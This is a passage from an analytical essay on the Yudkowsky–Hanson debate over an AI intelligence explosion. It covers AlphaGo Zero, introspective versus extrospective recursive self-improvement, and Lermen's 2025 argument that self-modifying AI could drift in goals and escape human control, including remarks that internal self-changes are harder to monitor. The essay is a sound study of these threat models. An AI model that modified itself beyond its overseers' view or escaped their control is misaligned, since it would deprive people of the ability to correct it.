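Yudkowsky expected the new loop either to stall or to explode, because steady progress would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. He compared it to nuclear fission. If each neutron leads to an average of 1.0006 new ones, one neutron becomes about 400 after 10,000 generations, whereas at 0.9994 the expected number falls to about 1/400. In this comparison, the multiplication factor stays fixed. If improvements get harder to find, the factor falls as the process goes on, and rapid growth can become slow growth without any fine-tuning at the start.

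Another reader, Finney, asked what would make one memory algorithm better than another. One might store information better but retrieve it worse, or give better answers more slowly. Yudkowsky replied that a sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for, and could judge a change by how much it helped other mental tasks. He conceded that an AI without such insight would have more trouble rewriting itself, and that human programmers would probably do most of the work. This is the evaluator problem again, and Eurisko got stuck at roughly this point.

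Hanson objected more generally that anything new can be described as unprecedented or as another example of something familiar, depending on which features one emphasises. He argued that growth of one kind had opened up further ways to grow in earlier cases too, and for him the question was how closely those cases resemble an AI that redesigns itself. Yudkowsky answered that a description too coarse to include the new loop cannot be used to predict what the loop will do. He was right, but including the loop in the description does not show how strong it is.

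### The dispute over Go

When AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, Yudkowsky wrote that it favoured his side of the debate with Hanson. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he comes close to saying that the program was not an example of recursive self-improvement, though people sometimes read him as saying that it was.

Most of Yudkowsky's 2008 case for an intelligence explosion had been about self-improvement. But Go programs went from posing no serious threat to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years because DeepMind had improved and simplified the architecture. He concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM", and admitted he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress.

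He also thought the result counted against two of Hanson's views. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than architecture, but AlphaGo Zero had become stronger without centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson had also expected AI to depend on components from many companies, whereas a single laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simple design.

In his first reply, Hanson agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the whole economy. In another post about progress in Go, he argued that a single innovation can transform one firm's product, but a nation grows much more steadily because it combines the work of so many firms. He likened a Go program to one product, and an AI that could do nearly all economically important mental work to a nation.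 Hanson invited his opponents to collect data on software projects and show that some AI software breaks this pattern.

Hanson's second reply was about complexity. Computer science already had simple general tools that were superhuman at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. Most software solves problems by combining many tools, and managing the combination is usually the hard part.

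Hanson (2010) had used a similar argument years earlier in *Is the City-ularity Near?* He observed that cities work well mostly because people get many details right, so nobody expects a mathematical theory of cities to make one suddenly far better than the rest. He thought minds were like cities in this respect.

In a 2017 discussion of Hanson's reply, one commenter suggested that Yudkowsky's position would be supported by long-run data in which AI systems became more capable without becoming more complex. Yudkowsky later said that something like this had happened. He was surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalise, and by how quickly such systems improved with more computing power.

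The success of language models favours Yudkowsky on complexity, because they perform a wide range of tasks with a fairly uniform architecture. Go was never a good test of breadth because it is one game. Hanson's doubts about a small team overtaking the world also still stand, since large, competing companies with enormous computing budgets, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are developing the leading models.

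The same development weakened part of Yudkowsky's original case, because it showed that fast progress was possible without the recursive self-improvement he had expected to cause it. He reasoned that if systems could reach or pass human ability just by growing larger, they would not need to improve themselves to get there. He therefore found it more plausible than before that AI might spend some time at such levels before any explosion began.

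### Introspective and extrospective self-improvement

The forum participant who saw self-play as a source of data was using a distinction between two kinds of recursive self-improvement. In the introspective kind, an AI observes and modifies its own thinking as it thinks, with access that no outsider has. In the extrospective kind, AI systems do the work human researchers now do. They read papers, write code, run experiments and analyse the results.

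On this view, an AI that builds new scaffolds for itself and tests them on a benchmark is improving itself extrospectively, but if people build and test the same scaffolds, the process is not recursive self-improvement. The participant also excluded AlphaGo from recursive self-improvement because, although its training formed a closed loop, the program did not investigate how to improve itself.

The distinction matters in practice because people can inspect the code and experiments of an extrospective process, but may have less opportunity to monitor changes a system makes within its own thinking.

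Existing systems don't fit this division neatly. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents edit copies of their own code from outside, much as a human programmer would. Irie and colleagues built a network that modifies itself from within but doesn't understand what it is changing. An AI might also study interpretability, the field concerned with how neural networks work internally, until it understood its own network well enough to design a successor. Research that began as extrospective could then become introspective.

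Another participant doubted that introspection would add much. If it mainly meant catching predictable reasoning mistakes, such as confirmation bias, gradient descent might already correct them after each attempt.

### Lermen's argument from self-understanding

In 2025 Lermen argued that Yudkowsky's case for an almost certain intelligence explosion does not simply carry over to automated AI research. Lermen says Yudkowsky was describing an AI that understood its own algorithms and could edit them directly, with very fast feedback. Today's language models, Lermen argues, have no special insight into their own weights, and when they do AI research, they mostly curate data, tune settings and improve training environments, as people do.

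Lermen's example is an AI whose working memory is too small for research. A system that understood itself could enlarge that memory directly, while a language model might recognise the weakness without knowing how to correct it.

The difference also affects goals. An AI that understood how its own preferences were stored might be able to preserve them. Automated researchers would have to build successors they did not fully understand, and the goals might drift from one generation to the next. Lermen therefore does not regard automated research as safe. Automated research should still speed up AI development substantially, and Lermen expects both processes to eventually lead to a loss of human control unless something prevents it.

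The premise about insight holds for weights but less well for everything around them. A language model can read its own scaffold and the code that trains its successor, and ELITE improved its scaffold mainly by reading it. The conclusion also assumes that improvement would be fast because of self-understanding. Replying to a similar claim, one reader pointed out that AI has advanced through more computing power, human research and experiments, while direct edits to models have contributed little, and asked why that should change.

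Yudkowsky's own account of evolution supports this doubt. Natural selection has no insight, yet he saw no sign of diminishing returns in its search for better brains, at least up to the human level. Human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size. Since evolution took hundreds of millions of years, this suggests that a process without insight can keep improving, but not that it can do so quickly. The recent acceleration at Anthropic is better evidence about speed, and it happened without models that understood their own weights.

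On Yudkowsky's levels, the notes and score-tracking code that hyperagents wrote for later versions resemble metaknowledge, much like scientific method. These systems edit themselves quickly, but the weights that produce most of their thinking stay the same. AI companies do replace those weights, but only by training a new model, which still involves people and can take months. So far, neither process matches the one Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, in which a single system would rewrite its own thinking directly and at high speed.
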